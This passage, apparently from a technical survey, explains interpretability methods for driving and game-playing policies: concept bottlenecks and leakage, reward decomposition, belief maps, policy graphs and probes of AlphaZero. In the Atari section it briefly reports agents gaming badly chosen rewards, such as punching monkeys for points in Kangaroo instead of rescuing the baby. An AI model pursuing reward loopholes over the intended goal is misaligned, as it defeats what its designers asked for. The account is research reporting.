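The comparison supports training the stages together more than it supports removing readable quantities, because UniTeD still outputs its perception and predictions. Chen, Wu and colleagues, who favour joint training, also stress that an end-to-end system need not be a single black box. A benchmark score doesn't measure whether people can find a fault, and being able to do so was the staged eye system's main advantage when it was used with a new scanner.

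The strength of the argument that stages lose information depends on what the stages pass on. Ten subscores were enough for the credit model to match its rivals, and a map of the retina was enough for the eye system to match a direct network. By contrast, a set of boxes is a much poorer summary of a busy street. Designers could add more quantities, such as turn signals, gestures and road grip, but people would have to label these in large amounts of driving data. Chen, Wu and colleagues already consider the cost of labels a serious concern.

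Accumulated error is easier to reduce while keeping the stages. De Fauw and colleagues trained their second network on the maps their first one actually produced, and a carmaker could likewise train a planner on the detector's actual output, including its mistakes. This wouldn't help when the detector misses a pedestrian entirely, unless the planner has another source of information. A second route from the sensors to the planner would make the car safer in such cases, but it would make the explanation less complete. The carmaker could partly make up for this by recording when the second route changed the plan.

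### What vehicle regulators ask for

The EU's AI Act leaves explanations of automated driving to vehicle law. On 24 June 2026, a United Nations forum adopted the first international vehicle regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must present a *safety case*, a structured, evidence-backed argument that the vehicle is safe enough to sell. They must also monitor and report on their vehicles' performance on the road. According to S&P Global, the system must drive at least as well as a competent human.

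GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that a co-chair of the group drafting the rules said the drafts rely more on the safety case, safety management and monitoring than on pass/fail criteria. The rules don't prescribe a particular architecture through a long list of tests, so a manufacturer with a parallel network could try to make its case from driving results, and one with separate modules could also present evidence about each module.

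Vehicles must also carry a data recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the forum considered a proposal in March 2026 to require camera images from seven seconds before a triggering event, such as a collision, to seven seconds after it. The drafters revised the recording requirements again before adopting the regulation in June, so the final version may differ.

Images like these would let an investigator see whether a cyclist was visible and estimate how far away she was. In a car with separate modules, the investigator could compare the images with the recorded detections and find the stage that failed. In a car whose detections are side outputs, the same comparison could show that the detector had found the cyclist, but the investigator still wouldn't know why the car didn't brake.

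## Policies trained to decide through named concepts

A car can show a pedestrian on its display without using that detection to decide when to brake. One way to prevent this is to use a *concept bottleneck*, a model that first predicts concepts and then decides from those predictions alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) gave a general method for turning an ordinary neural network into one. The idea predates that paper, which lists the eye-scan system of De Fauw and colleagues among its then-recent revivals.

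### A predictor and a rule

The concept predictor g takes an input x, such as an X-ray, and outputs a value for each concept. The decision rule f receives only those values and outputs the answer. The whole model is f(g(x)), so the input can affect the answer only through the concept values.

To build one, engineers resize a layer of the network so that it has one unit per concept. During training they penalise each unit for disagreeing with the label that people gave its concept. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts:

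- **Independent:** g learns to predict the concepts, and f separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. Once in use, f has to work with g's imperfect predictions.
- **Sequential:** g learns first, and f then learns from g's predictions, including the mistakes.
- **Joint:** both learn at once, minimising the error in the answer plus λ times the error in the concepts. A large λ keeps the concepts close to their labels. A small λ lets the network bend them if this improves the answer.

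One test was to grade arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten signs that radiologists also use, such as bone spurs. The other was to tell 200 bird species apart in photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour.

| Training | Typical error in knee grade | Birds misidentified |
|---|---:|---:|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 17.5% |

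Using concepts did not make predictions worse on the knees, and a sequential model trained on a quarter of the X-rays did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of them. On the birds, using concepts lowered accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Radiologists themselves use the ten signs to assign the grade, whereas a list of 112 attributes probably leaves out a lot of what distinguishes 200 species.

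### Correcting one concept

Suppose a braking car has three concepts, each with a value between 0 and 1, and brakes when this total is above zero:

4 × "pedestrian crossing" + 2 × "road icy" + 2 × "closing fast" − 3

The predictor gives 0.2, 0.1 and 0.9 for the three concepts. The total is 0.8 + 0.2 + 1.8 − 3 = −0.2, so the car coasts. An investigator watches the recording and sees a pedestrian in dark clothing. She changes the first value, for the pedestrian, to 1 and reruns the rule. The total rises to 3.0 and the car brakes, so the error was in the predictor, not the rule. She can also work out that any pedestrian value above 0.25 would have made the car brake.

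Koh and colleagues simulated corrections like this by replacing predicted concepts with the true ones from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten knee concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. With all ten corrected, the independent model did best, since its rule was trained on true values. No person made these corrections, so testing whether people would make them well requires experiments with human users.

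Correcting the concepts can also make predictions worse. When Koh and colleagues trained a joint model on the knee task with λ at only 0.01, giving it the true concepts made its grades slightly less accurate. The units' values had moved away from the concept labels, and the rule was fitted to those values rather than to the true ones. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), which repeats the two tasks, also reports that its results depend heavily on λ.

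Replacing the knee model's small neural network f with a weighted sum made the last step easier to read but corrections less effective, even though the two versions were about equally accurate before correction. Koh and colleagues could not explain why.

Correcting a concept's value shows how the model's output depends on that concept, which may differ from how the actual outcome depends on it. For example, swelling could help predict arthritis without causing it. The model might then have given a lower grade without the swelling, but that would not be a reason to treat the swelling.

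### From predictions to policies

In a policy, f outputs an action instead of a grade, and one wrong concept can lead the policy into situations where it makes further mistakes.

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained teams of robots to defend a location in a game of tag. The named concepts in their policies included whether an opponent was close enough to tag, which opponent to chase, and whether the attackers were sweeping left, sweeping right or moving at random. An expert could overwrite a wrong concept value during play. This helped when the researchers moved policies from simulation to real robots, which handled differently from the simulated ones.

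In the "hard" version of the policy, the robots acted on the concepts alone. The "soft" version used fewer concepts and added a *residual*, a set of unlabelled numbers that carries information the concepts leave out. The soft version therefore lacks sufficiency by design. An explanation such as "It turned left because the attackers were sweeping left" might give only part of the reason, and the expert can't correct the rest.

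Zabounidis and colleagues trained the residual to be uncorrelated with the concepts. This helps, but uncorrelated quantities can still carry information about each other. The researchers suspect that a larger residual makes a policy harder to understand and correct, but they left a full test to later work.

### The Pong player that watched the wrong paddle

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) built policies called SCoBots for nine Atari games. A SCoBot starts from a list of the objects on the screen and their positions. Fixed formulas turn the list into relations, such as the distance between two objects or an object's speed. A small neural network learns to choose actions from these relations, and the researchers then convert it into a decision tree. The tree plays the game, so anyone who reads it is reading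 the policy. In a skiing game, for example, one branch steers right when the left flag is more than 15 pixels away in a given direction.

In Pong, each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball. The SCoBot averaged 17.2 points, against 14.6 for a human player. Its tree showed that it largely ignored the ball and positioned its paddle based on the vertical distance to the opponent's paddle. This worked because the game makes the opponent's paddle follow the ball, and their heights were 99.6% correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may have made the opponent's paddle a more reliable guide.

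To check this reading, Delfosse and colleagues made the opponent invisible but let it keep playing. The SCoBot's score fell to the level of random play, as did the scores of ordinary deep networks trained on the same game. Those networks had seemed to be playing sensibly because importance maps, which highlight the parts of the picture that affect a network's output, had marked both paddles and the ball. The tree revealed a weakness that the maps had not shown. A car that brakes for the brake lights ahead rather than for the vehicle would have the same kind of fault.

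Because the objects had names, the researchers could fix the problem simply by deleting the opponent from the list and retraining the policy. The new SCoBot averaged 17.5 points in normal Pong and could also play against the invisible opponent.

The policies also exposed a badly chosen reward. In Kangaroo, the player is meant to climb up and rescue a baby kangaroo, but the policy punched monkeys on the bottom floor because that earned more points. An extra reward for getting closer to the baby made it finish the level. Such rewards can be hard to write even when the quantities are readable. In the skiing game, a reward for being near the flags taught the policy to stop between them, so the researchers had to add another for speed.

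Delfosse and colleagues took the list of objects from the game's memory, which is far more reliable than finding them in an image. When they removed 5% of objects from the list and added errors of a few pixels to the positions, performance dropped noticeably only in Kangaroo. However, they ran this test on versions that kept the neural network, not on the trees. A list of objects also can't describe everything that matters, such as the layout of the maze in Ms. Pac-Man.

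### Who supplies the concepts, and at what price

Someone has to choose the concepts and label examples of them. Radiologists did this for the knees, and crowdworkers labelled the birds. Methods that select concepts by their relevance to the decision can shorten a list of candidates, but people still have to write the list.

Labelling is a bigger problem for policies, which may pass through millions of states during training. *LICORICE* (Ye, Milani and colleagues, 2024) reduced the number of labels in three ways.

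First, their method spreads labelling throughout training. A policy that can't yet open a door never reaches the room behind it, so labels collected only at the start would not cover that room. The method labels some states, trains the concept predictor, freezes it while the decision rule improves, and then uses the better policy to collect new states.

Second, the method skips states at random, because consecutive moments in a game look nearly identical.

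Third, it trains several concept predictors and collects labels where they disagree most. For a concept with separate categories, the disagreement is 1 minus the share of predictors that gave the most common answer. If three out of five predictors give "door open" and two give "door closed", the disagreement is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. If all five agree, it is 0, and a label would probably do little to improve the predictors.

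With these changes, Ye and colleagues needed at most 500 labels in three simple environments, and at most 5,000 in Boxing and Pong, without losing performance. They took the labels from the games' own code or memory, as a stand-in for a person who never makes mistakes. When GPT-4o, a 2024 model that can interpret images, supplied the labels instead, it did well in some games but not in others. Real traffic has no game code to provide labels, so a carmaker would depend on people or on models like GPT-4o.

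### How extra information gets through a concept

Leakage can occur even if f receives nothing but concept values. Suppose a car is travelling at 14 m/s, 50 metres from a crossing. It would need about 10 metres to stop on a dry road and 49 metres on ice. Its only concept is "pedestrian crossing", and the display shows "yes" for any score above 0.5. Joint training has produced these scores, and a rule that brakes above 0.9:

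| Scene | Score | Display | Action |
|---|---:|---|---|
| No pedestrian, dry road | 0.05 | No | Coast |
| No pedestrian, ice | 0.20 | No | Coast |
| Pedestrian, dry road | 0.80 | Yes | Coast for now |
| Pedestrian, ice | 0.95 | Yes | Brake |

The display is right every time, so a test of concept accuracy would show no errors. But the score also reveals whether the road is icy. If the four scenes are equally common, the score carries two bits of information, one more than a yes-or-no answer, and that extra bit is leakage.

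The leakage also makes corrections unreliable. Suppose an investigator takes the dry scene with the pedestrian and sets the concept to 1, a definite "yes". The display already showed "yes", so as far as she can tell she has changed nothing, but the car now brakes.

Passing only "yes" or "no" to the rule would stop this leak. The car would then have to treat both roads alike, unless its designers added "road icy" as a concept.

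### A penalty for saying too much

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that the usual training method allows leakage because it rewards a unit for containing enough information to predict its concept but doesn't penalise it for containing anything else. In the extreme case, a unit could encode the whole image and still meet the training objective, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

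Their remedy adds the opposite requirement, that the concept should be enough to predict the unit's value. This is a form of *information bottleneck*, a training objective that makes a model discard information irrelevant to a chosen purpose. For a yes-or-no concept, the requirement becomes a penalty on the squared distance between the unit's value and a fixed target of 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no".

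In the icy road example, a score of 0.80 corresponds to a value of about 1.39 before the network converts it to a probability, and 0.95 corresponds to 2.94. The penalty is therefore about 2.6 for the first score and almost zero for the second. The network can remove both penalties only by moving both values to 3, which makes the roads indistinguishable under the rule. The weight γ sets how much the penalty counts relative to getting the right answer.

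Almudévar and colleagues measured leakage by withholding some known factors from the list of concepts, such as the colours of the floor and wall in computer-generated pictures of shapes. They then estimated how much of the uncertainty about these factors the units removed, beyond what the true concepts already gave away. All the figures are percentages:

| Task | Measure | Ordinary bottleneck | Weak penalty | Strong penalty |
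|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Shapes | Leakage | 18.1 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| | Correct answers | 100.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Birds | Leakage | 3.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| | Correct answers | 77.6 | 78.3 | 73.5 |
| Animals and vehicles | Leakage | 18.5 | 18.0 | 17.6 |
| | Correct answers | 73.8 | 72.4 | 70.5 |

The strong penalty removed the measured leakage from the pictures of shapes but barely reduced it in the photographs of animals and vehicles. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing it completely is hard when images vary a lot. Concept accuracy hardly changed. At least with weak and medium penalties, corrections worked better than in an ordinary bottleneck, where correcting several concepts sometimes increased errors.

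The perfect score under the weak penalty is suspicious. Models that had to name the shape from yes-or-no concepts were right only about 30% of the time, so the concepts contain very little information about shape. A model that gets every shape right must be receiving the shape through its concept units. The 2.5% leakage figure doesn't include this because it covers only the floor and wall colours.

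The fall to 30% is also weaker evidence against the penalty than it seems. It shows how little the chosen concepts could explain, which was not apparent from the 100% figure.

### Birds recognised by their heads

Leakage may also account for much of the success on birds. In Koh and colleagues' version of the data, if most photographs of crows have the label "black wings", every photograph of a crow gets it, even when the wings aren't visible. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) found in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* that these labels matched what people had recorded for each photograph only about 82% of the time.

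A model that predicted only the attributes visible in each image would therefore match the species-wide labels about 82% of the time. Koh and colleagues' models matched them about 97% of the time. To reach 97%, a model has to identify the species from other clues and fill in its typical attributes, so the explanation "It is a crow because it has black wings" reverses the order in which the model made its predictions.

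Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the recorded attributes of each photograph, without the image. The best classifier identified 37.5% of the birds, while published accuracies for concept bottlenecks are commonly above 70%. The true limit on accuracy from attributes alone could be higher, because only one crowdworker labelled each photograph, and some labels are wrong.

To find where the rest came from, the researchers built models in which each concept score could depend on only a small patch of the photograph. The share of species they could recover from the scores fell from 72% to 43%. Training the concepts jointly with the species raised that share to 55%, but concept accuracy dropped from 90% to 71%.

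Even with the small patches, a score didn't necessarily measure the attribute it was named for. The models often used the bird's head to predict attributes of its body, wings and tail, because the head is a good clue to the species. Labels for individual photographs reduced this reliance on the head.

Turning every score into "yes" or "no" doesn't solve the problem here, because the pattern of answers across 112 attributes can still identify the species. A long enough list of true-or-false facts can identify a person in the same way.

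Saralajew and colleagues accept some leakage because it can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete. They want developers to find out where the extra accuracy comes from before crediting it to the concepts. People who rely on the explanation need to know at least the source of that accuracy.

### A Go player with unnamed concepts

If a program finds the concepts itself, nobody has to label anything. For the Go policy in *Prism*, a program sorts board positions into 64 groups by the similarity of a trained network's internal activity, and a second network chooses a move from the group's number alone. One such policy won 99.1% of its games against the program GnuGo, compared with 98.5% for the original network.

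The groups affect the moves. Replacing a position's group with another changed the chosen move in 69.4% of 2,500 trials. Playing random moves in positions from group C16 cut the win rate from 100% to 51.8%. Doing the same in C47, which is more than twice as common, cut it only to 90.6%, so the number of positions affected can't by itself explain the drop.

*Prism* does not describe the meaning of C16 in words and leaves pairing the groups with language to future research. One could show Go players positions from C16, ask what the positions have in common, and see whether the players can pick out new ones. *Prism* reports no such test.

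Some groups may not have a neat description. Sorting the same positions again from different random starting points produced groups that only partly matched. Winning is also weak evidence that a group captures a strategy, because another policy won 98% of its games with every position in the same group.

The Go policy's problem is therefore nearly the opposite of the one with the bird attributes, which have clear names but scores that may measure something else. C16 has been shown to affect the move, but it has no name. Even with a 64-row table of the policy's preferred moves, a player would not know why it made any of them.

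The same method failed on Breakout, an Atari game in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle. The score fell from 15.1 points per life to 0.3, the same as random play. The groups did not distinguish which way the ball was moving. A person choosing concepts would probably have included the ball's direction, and SCoBots can calculate it as a relation.

### Whether performance falls

Delfosse and colleagues report that SCoBots did at least as well as ordinary deep networks in all nine Atari games. However, some of those networks performed poorly. In Kangaroo, the guided SCoBot scored 4,050 and the deep network 790, whereas the same kind of network scored 13,297 in an older version of the game software. The scores aren't directly comparable because the versions handle actions differently, but the gap makes the claim of equal performance less convincing.

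Human guidance can also lower scores. In Boxing, the SCoBot scored 97 with all its concepts and 69 after the researchers removed those they considered unimportant. The deep network scored 90.

A bottleneck can be more accurate than an ordinary network when image backgrounds change between training and testing. Koh and colleagues pasted each species of bird onto its own type of background, such as a forest path, then swapped the backgrounds for the test. The ordinary network misidentified 63% of the birds, compared with 48% for the joint bottleneck. Many species share an attribute such as "black wings", so the attribute appeared against many backgrounds in training and the model was less likely to associate it with any one of them.

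Matching an ordinary network's accuracy does not show that a model can rely on named concepts without losing accuracy, because a leaking model can pass the missing information through its concept scores. A fairer comparison would limit this leakage before measuring accuracy. If accuracy then drops sharply, as it did with the pictures of shapes, the designers need better concepts. They could also add a residual and tell people that the named concepts are only part of the reason for a decision.

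## Values, goals and forecasts as reasons for an action

Suppose an automated taxi drives away from the passenger it is supposed to collect. A concept bottleneck might correctly show that the passenger is waiting, the road is clear and the tank holds 9 units of fuel. Someone could even find a rule, such as "with less than 10 units, turn left", that predicts the turn every time. But the rule would not explain that the taxi is going to refuel first because it would otherwise probably run out of fuel before finishing the trip.

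People usually explain behaviour by its purpose. *What Did You Think Would Happen?* (Yau, Russell and Hadfield, 2020) cites an estimate that about 70% of everyday explanations refer to what someone intended. Research on explaining reinforcement learning has mostly used other kinds of explanation. Saulières counts 90 works that explain single actions, about a third of them through expected outcomes, and only 13 that explain a sequence of actions.

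### Splitting the reward into named parts

A value function expresses a forecast as a single number. Suppose a car is approaching a cyclist and can either brake or overtake. If braking has a value of −21 and overtaking −24, the car will brake, but nobody can tell from the two totals whether safety, traffic rules or fuel made the difference.

Juozapaitis, Koul and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Reward Decomposition*, get more out of the values by splitting the reward before training. The designers name its parts, and the agent learns a separate value for each. It then takes the action whose values have the highest sum. With invented numbers, the car's values might look like this:

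| Part of the reward | Brake | Overtake | Advantage of braking |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Collisions | −2 | −11 | +9 |
| Traffic rules | −1 | −5 | +4 |
| Keeping to the lane | 0 | −1 | +1 |
| Journey time | −9 | −3 | −6 |
| Comfort | −6 | −2 | −4 |
| Energy | −3 | −2 | −1 |
| Total | −21 | −24 | +3 |

The last column is already an explanation, but six reasons are a lot for a passenger to weigh. Juozapaitis and colleagues shorten the list to a *minimal sufficient explanation*:

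1. Add up the disadvantages of braking: 6 + 4 + 1 = 11.
2. Take the advantages, largest first, until they exceed 11. Collisions alone give 9, which is too little. Adding traffic rules gives 13, so the lane can be left out.
3. To show why both advantages are needed, drop the smaller one, which leaves 9. Then take the disadvantages, largest first, until they exceed 9. Journey time gives 6, and adding comfort gives 10, so energy can be left out too.

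The passenger can then hear that the car braked because the lower risk of a collision or a traffic offence outweighed the delay and discomfort. "Sufficient" means only that these reasons are enough to justify the choice on the car's own figures. If every part favours braking, both lists are empty because there is nothing to outweigh. In some other cases, the explanation needs every part, so it is no shorter than the table.

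The same numbers can show which outcomes the car intended and which were side effects. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proposes that an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action at least as good. If overtaking had the same −2 for collisions as braking, its total would rise to −15 and it would be better than braking, so avoiding a collision was part of the car's aim. If overtaking instead had the same −9 for journey time as braking, its total would fall to −30 and braking would still be better, so the delay was a side effect.

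### When the parts add up

The parts add up to the true value of an action only if they are all calculated for the same behaviour afterwards. Juozapaitis and colleagues ensure this during training by finding the next action with the highest total across all parts and updating every part as if the agent will take that action. They prove that each part then converges to its correct value, provided the agent stores a separate entry for each pair of state and action and keeps trying every pair. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, though in a small grid world the network version came very close to the true values.

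HRA, an earlier method, estimates the value of each type of reward separately, assuming the agent will next take the best action for that reward. In the grid world, a treasure chest was worth 15 points and ended the game, and gold bars were worth 10 each. From the square directly below the chest, the HRA agent repeatedly walked into a wall until the game ended. Going up would have earned 15 points. Walking into the wall kept both prizes available, so its estimated value included both the chest and the gold, which came to 25 points with a single bar, ignoring discounting. Walking into the wall had the higher estimate at every step, so the agent collected neither prize.

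A third method learns the values of a policy that still makes random moves as part of its training. Those values may not be accurate for the policy in use, which makes no random moves. For example, a car trained this way might report a high risk of collision because its values include random swerves that it won't make in use.

### What a named part can hide

Even correct parts may not match what the designers had in mind. Juozapaitis and colleagues also trained agents to land a simulated rocket. The reward included 100 points for a safe landing, −100 for a crash, and smaller *shaping rewards*, which guide learning by favouring things like low speed and closeness to the landing pad. Speed and distance decided almost everything the rocket did, even near the pad, where one would expect the danger of a crash to decide. The rocket landed reliably, but it would have been misleading to explain that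 it fired the engine to avoid crashing. A developer who knows this can test situations in which a slow rocket close to the pad is still in danger.

Some of the learned values were impossible. In the HRA version, the part for high speed could only subtract points, yet it had a large positive value. The researchers traced this to the training software, which produced small positive errors early on that later updates amplified. The error would have been hard to notice in a single total. These are benefits for developers, and only experiments with users can show whether the charts help anyone else.

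The parts are also easy to misread. *TalkToAgent* (2025) uses a language model to answer questions about a controller that keeps several tanks at their target levels. When asked what the controller was trying to achieve at a certain moment, the model answered that it was mainly trying to correct the level of one tank, because that tank was causing the largest penalty. But a large penalty only shows that the tank is off target, which does not establish that the action was meant to correct it. If the penalty would have been just as large under every other action, it had no influence on the choice.

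The system's answer to a "why not?" question is more convincing because it makes a comparison. When asked why the controller didn't hold two settings fixed for a while, the system answered with a simulation of those settings, which showed large, slow swings in the tank levels and a much lower reward.

### The outcomes behind a value

Named parts show what kinds of reward to expect from a policy, but not which situations will bring them. Yau and colleagues record those situations in a *belief map*, which estimates, for each state and action, how often the agent will visit every later state. Whenever training updates a value, a matching rule updates the map. If the values and maps are both stored in tables that start at zero, multiplying the expected visits by their rewards and summing the results gives exactly the learned value.

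Working backwards from the value to the map is impossible in general. Suppose a blackjack player gets 1 point for a win and −1 for a loss. Taking a card has a value of 0.1 whether it leads to 50% wins, 10% draws and 40% losses or to 55% wins and 45% losses. Yau and colleagues prove this with two routes that both end in a reward of 2, so the value of the starting position doesn't reveal which route the agent expects to take. They conclude that the agent has to learn the map alongside its values.

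Running the finished policy in a simulator would show which route it takes, but the map shows the forecast its values were based on, which can differ from what happens. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack agent on a small, fixed set of past experience. Its map showed a higher chance of going over 21 after taking a card than a well-trained agent's map did, and it stopped taking cards too early. Simulated games would have revealed the early stopping but not the bad forecast behind it.

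The guarantee no longer holds when neural networks replace the tables, because the map is then only a second network's estimate. Yau and colleagues warn that a wrong map could lead people to hold the wrong party accountable. Because a map with thousands of states would also be unreadable, they suggest mapping concepts instead, so that a chess program could explain a move by citing a pinned knight it predicts later in the game.

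### When each outcome is due

A belief map adds up visits over the whole future, so it doesn't show when anything will happen. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Temporal Policy Decomposition*, Ruggeri, Russo and colleagues (2025) train a separate forecaster for a finished policy that gives the probability of each event at each future step. The forecaster learns the expected total after one step, after two steps and so on. The difference between consecutive totals, corrected for discounting, is the forecast for a single step.

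They tried it on a simulated taxi that must collect and deliver a passenger. Each move uses one unit of fuel and has a 10% chance of failing because of traffic. With 10 units, the taxi will most likely collect the passenger at step 4 or 5 and deliver them at step 9 or 10. With 9 units, it will probably refuel first and collect the passenger at step 18 or later. An observer who sees only the two fuel levels has no obvious reason to expect such different routes.

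In another situation, the forecast showed that the policy's choice to go south was risky. Going south would most likely deliver the passenger at step 7, but it had about a 50% chance of running out of fuel at step 6. An operator would want to know about this risk, and a developer could respond by raising the penalty for an empty tank, which was 100 points, compared with a reward of 20 for a delivery.

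Ruggeri and colleagues call the forecasts reliable, and on average they were. Forecasts for deliveries after the policy's chosen action were typically off by about one percentage point. The worst errors were far larger, especially for actions the policy did not choose, where they reached 44 percentage points for deliveries and 78 for ordinary moves. People need the forecasts for unchosen actions when they ask why the taxi didn't go the other way.

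### A chain of grouped states

*Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Topin and Veloso, 2019) shows where an action fits in the policy as a whole by drawing an *abstracted policy graph*. Each box is a group of states, and each arrow shows where the policy's action leads and how often. The program first groups states by the action the policy takes. It then splits each group on the yes-or-no feature that makes the largest difference to the average value, and repeats this until no feature makes much difference. Finally, it counts how often recorded steps lead from one group to another.

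One of their examples is a factory that must make item 1. Making item 1 uses an item 3 and an item 4, and making item 3 uses another item 4. The best policy makes item 4, then 3, then 4 again, then 1. A supervisor who asks why the factory is making item 4 should get a different answer the second time. A graph of the policy would show the difference, because the arrow for making the first item 4 leads to a box where the policy makes item 3, and the arrow for making the second leads to a box where it makes item 1.

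In tasks like this, the graphs consistently predicted later actions when nothing was random. When chance decided whether making an item used up its ingredients, predictions got steadily worse the further ahead they went. The graphs stayed small even for tasks with more than a billion states. But Topin and Veloso tested only this one invented family of tasks, and they used values calculated directly from its known rules.

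Grouping states by value also has the problem that Yau and colleagues identified, because two states can share an action and a value but lead to different goals. *Intention-aware policy graphs* (2024) explicitly includes goals in the explanation and defines an intention as a state of affairs that an agent aims for and commits to.

### Reasons from an explicit planner

A planner uses a written model of what each action requires and changes to search for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. *Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making* (Baier, Keane and colleagues, 2026) describes several kinds of explanation that use this model. The simplest follows *causal links*, in which one action supplies what a later one needs, as making item 4 does for item 3. Another answers "why not?" by comparing the original plan with one that includes the user's suggestion.

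Sometimes the plan looks wrong only because the user is mistaken about the situation. *Model reconciliation* corrects the user's understanding. Saulières describes a version that looks for the fewest corrections needed for the user to also see the plan as the best one. A passenger who wonders why the taxi drove past a petrol station may only need to hear that the station was closed. Another method explains the drawbacks of meeting a request. For example, every plan that collects the passenger by noon might also involve running low on fuel.

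Explanations like these can be faithful because they come from the model the planner used to choose the action. But the model may be wrong. If a bridge has closed and nobody has updated the model, the planner can give a clear and faithful reason for driving to the bridge. Baier and colleagues say that two problems are still open: explaining events the model didn't capture, and explaining changes of plan along the way. A plan may also have thousands of steps, too many to read out. Researchers have also looked for planning inside trained networks, which have no written model to consult.

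### Policies that don't choose by value

These methods are harder to apply when values aren't used to choose the action. A car trained to imitate human drivers may never have received a reward. Other policies are trained with a value function but don't use it when they act. For example, A3C, a training method that Saulières describes, learns a policy and a value function together, but the finished policy can run without the value function. The values may show what training encouraged, but changing one wouldn't change the action.

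An engineer could still train a forecaster like the one Ruggeri and colleagues built, which treats the policy as a black box. It might correctly predict that braking now will probably prevent a collision two seconds later. A passenger would see that as a good reason to brake, but the forecast could be the same if the car were only reacting to the brake lights of the vehicle in front.

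## Quantities read out of a trained system: activations and written reasoning

An engineer with access to a self-driving car's network can examine its *activations*, the numbers its layers compute between input and action, to find out whether the car reacts to brake lights or calculates the time until impact. Some systems also write out their reasoning before they act, and reading it seems like an easier way to find this out.

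### What a successful probe shows

A *probe* is a simple model that predicts a quantity from a network's activations. The linear probes that Jeon and colleagues used on driving networks multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Even when a probe predicts the time to contact well, the network's braking may not depend on that information.

Suppose a driving network has only two activations. The first, a, rises as an obstacle grows in the picture. The second, b, is 1 when the brake lights ahead are on and 0 when they are off. A probe estimates the time to contact as 4 − 3a seconds and is always right. But the network uses a only for steering, and it brakes whenever b is 0.5 or more.

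To test whether the time to contact controls the brakes, the engineer has to change an activation and see whether the action changes as predicted. With b at 0, raising a from 0 to 0.83 lowers the probe's reading from 4 seconds to 1.5, but the car keeps coasting. So the probe can read the time to contact from the network's activations, but the time to contact doesn't control the brakes.

This test can also go wrong. In ordinary traffic, brake lights tend to come on as the gap closes, so a and b rise together. Training might then produce the probe 4 − 2a − b, which gives the same readings whenever a and b are equal. To lower this reading from 4 to 1.5, the engineer would usually shift both activations in proportion to their weights, setting a to 1 and b to 0.5. The car brakes, and the engineer wrongly concludes that the car uses the time to contact.

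A broken-down car with its lights off would expose the mistake. If a is 0.8 and b is 0, contact is 1.6 seconds away, but the second probe reads 2.4. The engineer should also try random changes of the same size, because any large enough disturbance might change a network's behavior.

### Chess concepts in a program that never saw a human game

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022), McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, investigated whether its network nevertheless represented the concepts that human players use.

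The network passes each position through 20 blocks of layers, with 16,384 activations at the end of each block. It then outputs a probability for every move and an expected result. For some concepts, the researchers used formulas from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess program that scores features such as king safety and piece mobility. They also wrote 116 formulas of their own, such as one for whether a player can capture the opponent's queen. They trained each probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and tested it on 30,000 others. They repeated this for every block and for versions of the network saved at different points in training.

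For comparison, the researchers ran the same probes on the raw board and on a network with random weights, and the probes scored low on both for many concepts. Scores were much higher in the trained network. They typically started to rise after about 32,000 of the million training steps. Measured block by block through the network, they levelled off about halfway.

A good probe score means that the network has put information about a position into a form from which a simple calculation can recover it. The board already contains all the information the network can have about the position, but the form of that information affects how easy it is to use. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) illustrate this in the preprint of *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* with an encrypted picture, which holds the same information as the original but is much harder to use.

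The quantity a probe recovers may also differ from its label. One probe of AlphaZero's network predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position. In its twelve worst overestimates of White's chances, White could always capture the black queen during an exchange of pieces. McGrath and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero's network looks slightly ahead in such exchanges, whereas Stockfish does this in a separate search. The probe was therefore probably picking up a somewhat different evaluation from Stockfish's.

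Probes could predict "imbalance", a concept that concerns the mix of pieces on each side, from AlphaZero's early blocks but not from its last one. Imbalance also had almost no weight in a formula fitted to predict AlphaZero's evaluation from six Stockfish concepts. It would therefore be wrong to explain a move by imbalance just because a probe had found it somewhere in the network.

The same kind of formula, fitted to the numbers of pieces, gave values for the queen, rook and other pieces close to those in chess books. Kramnik's judgement of the games is consistent with this. Before seeing the other results, he compared versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. He thought the version from step 32,000 valued pieces much more accurately than the one from step 16,000, which it beat in all 100 games. He saw king safety as the main improvement after step 32,000.

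McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations. The concepts and the better play appeared together, but they did not change a concept inside the network and check whether the move changed. Their work gives partial evidence of correct meaning for many concepts, but no direct evidence of causal use. It doesn't establish sufficiency either, and they could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers.

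### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

A probe can find only concepts that someone has thought to look for. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that human players might not have.

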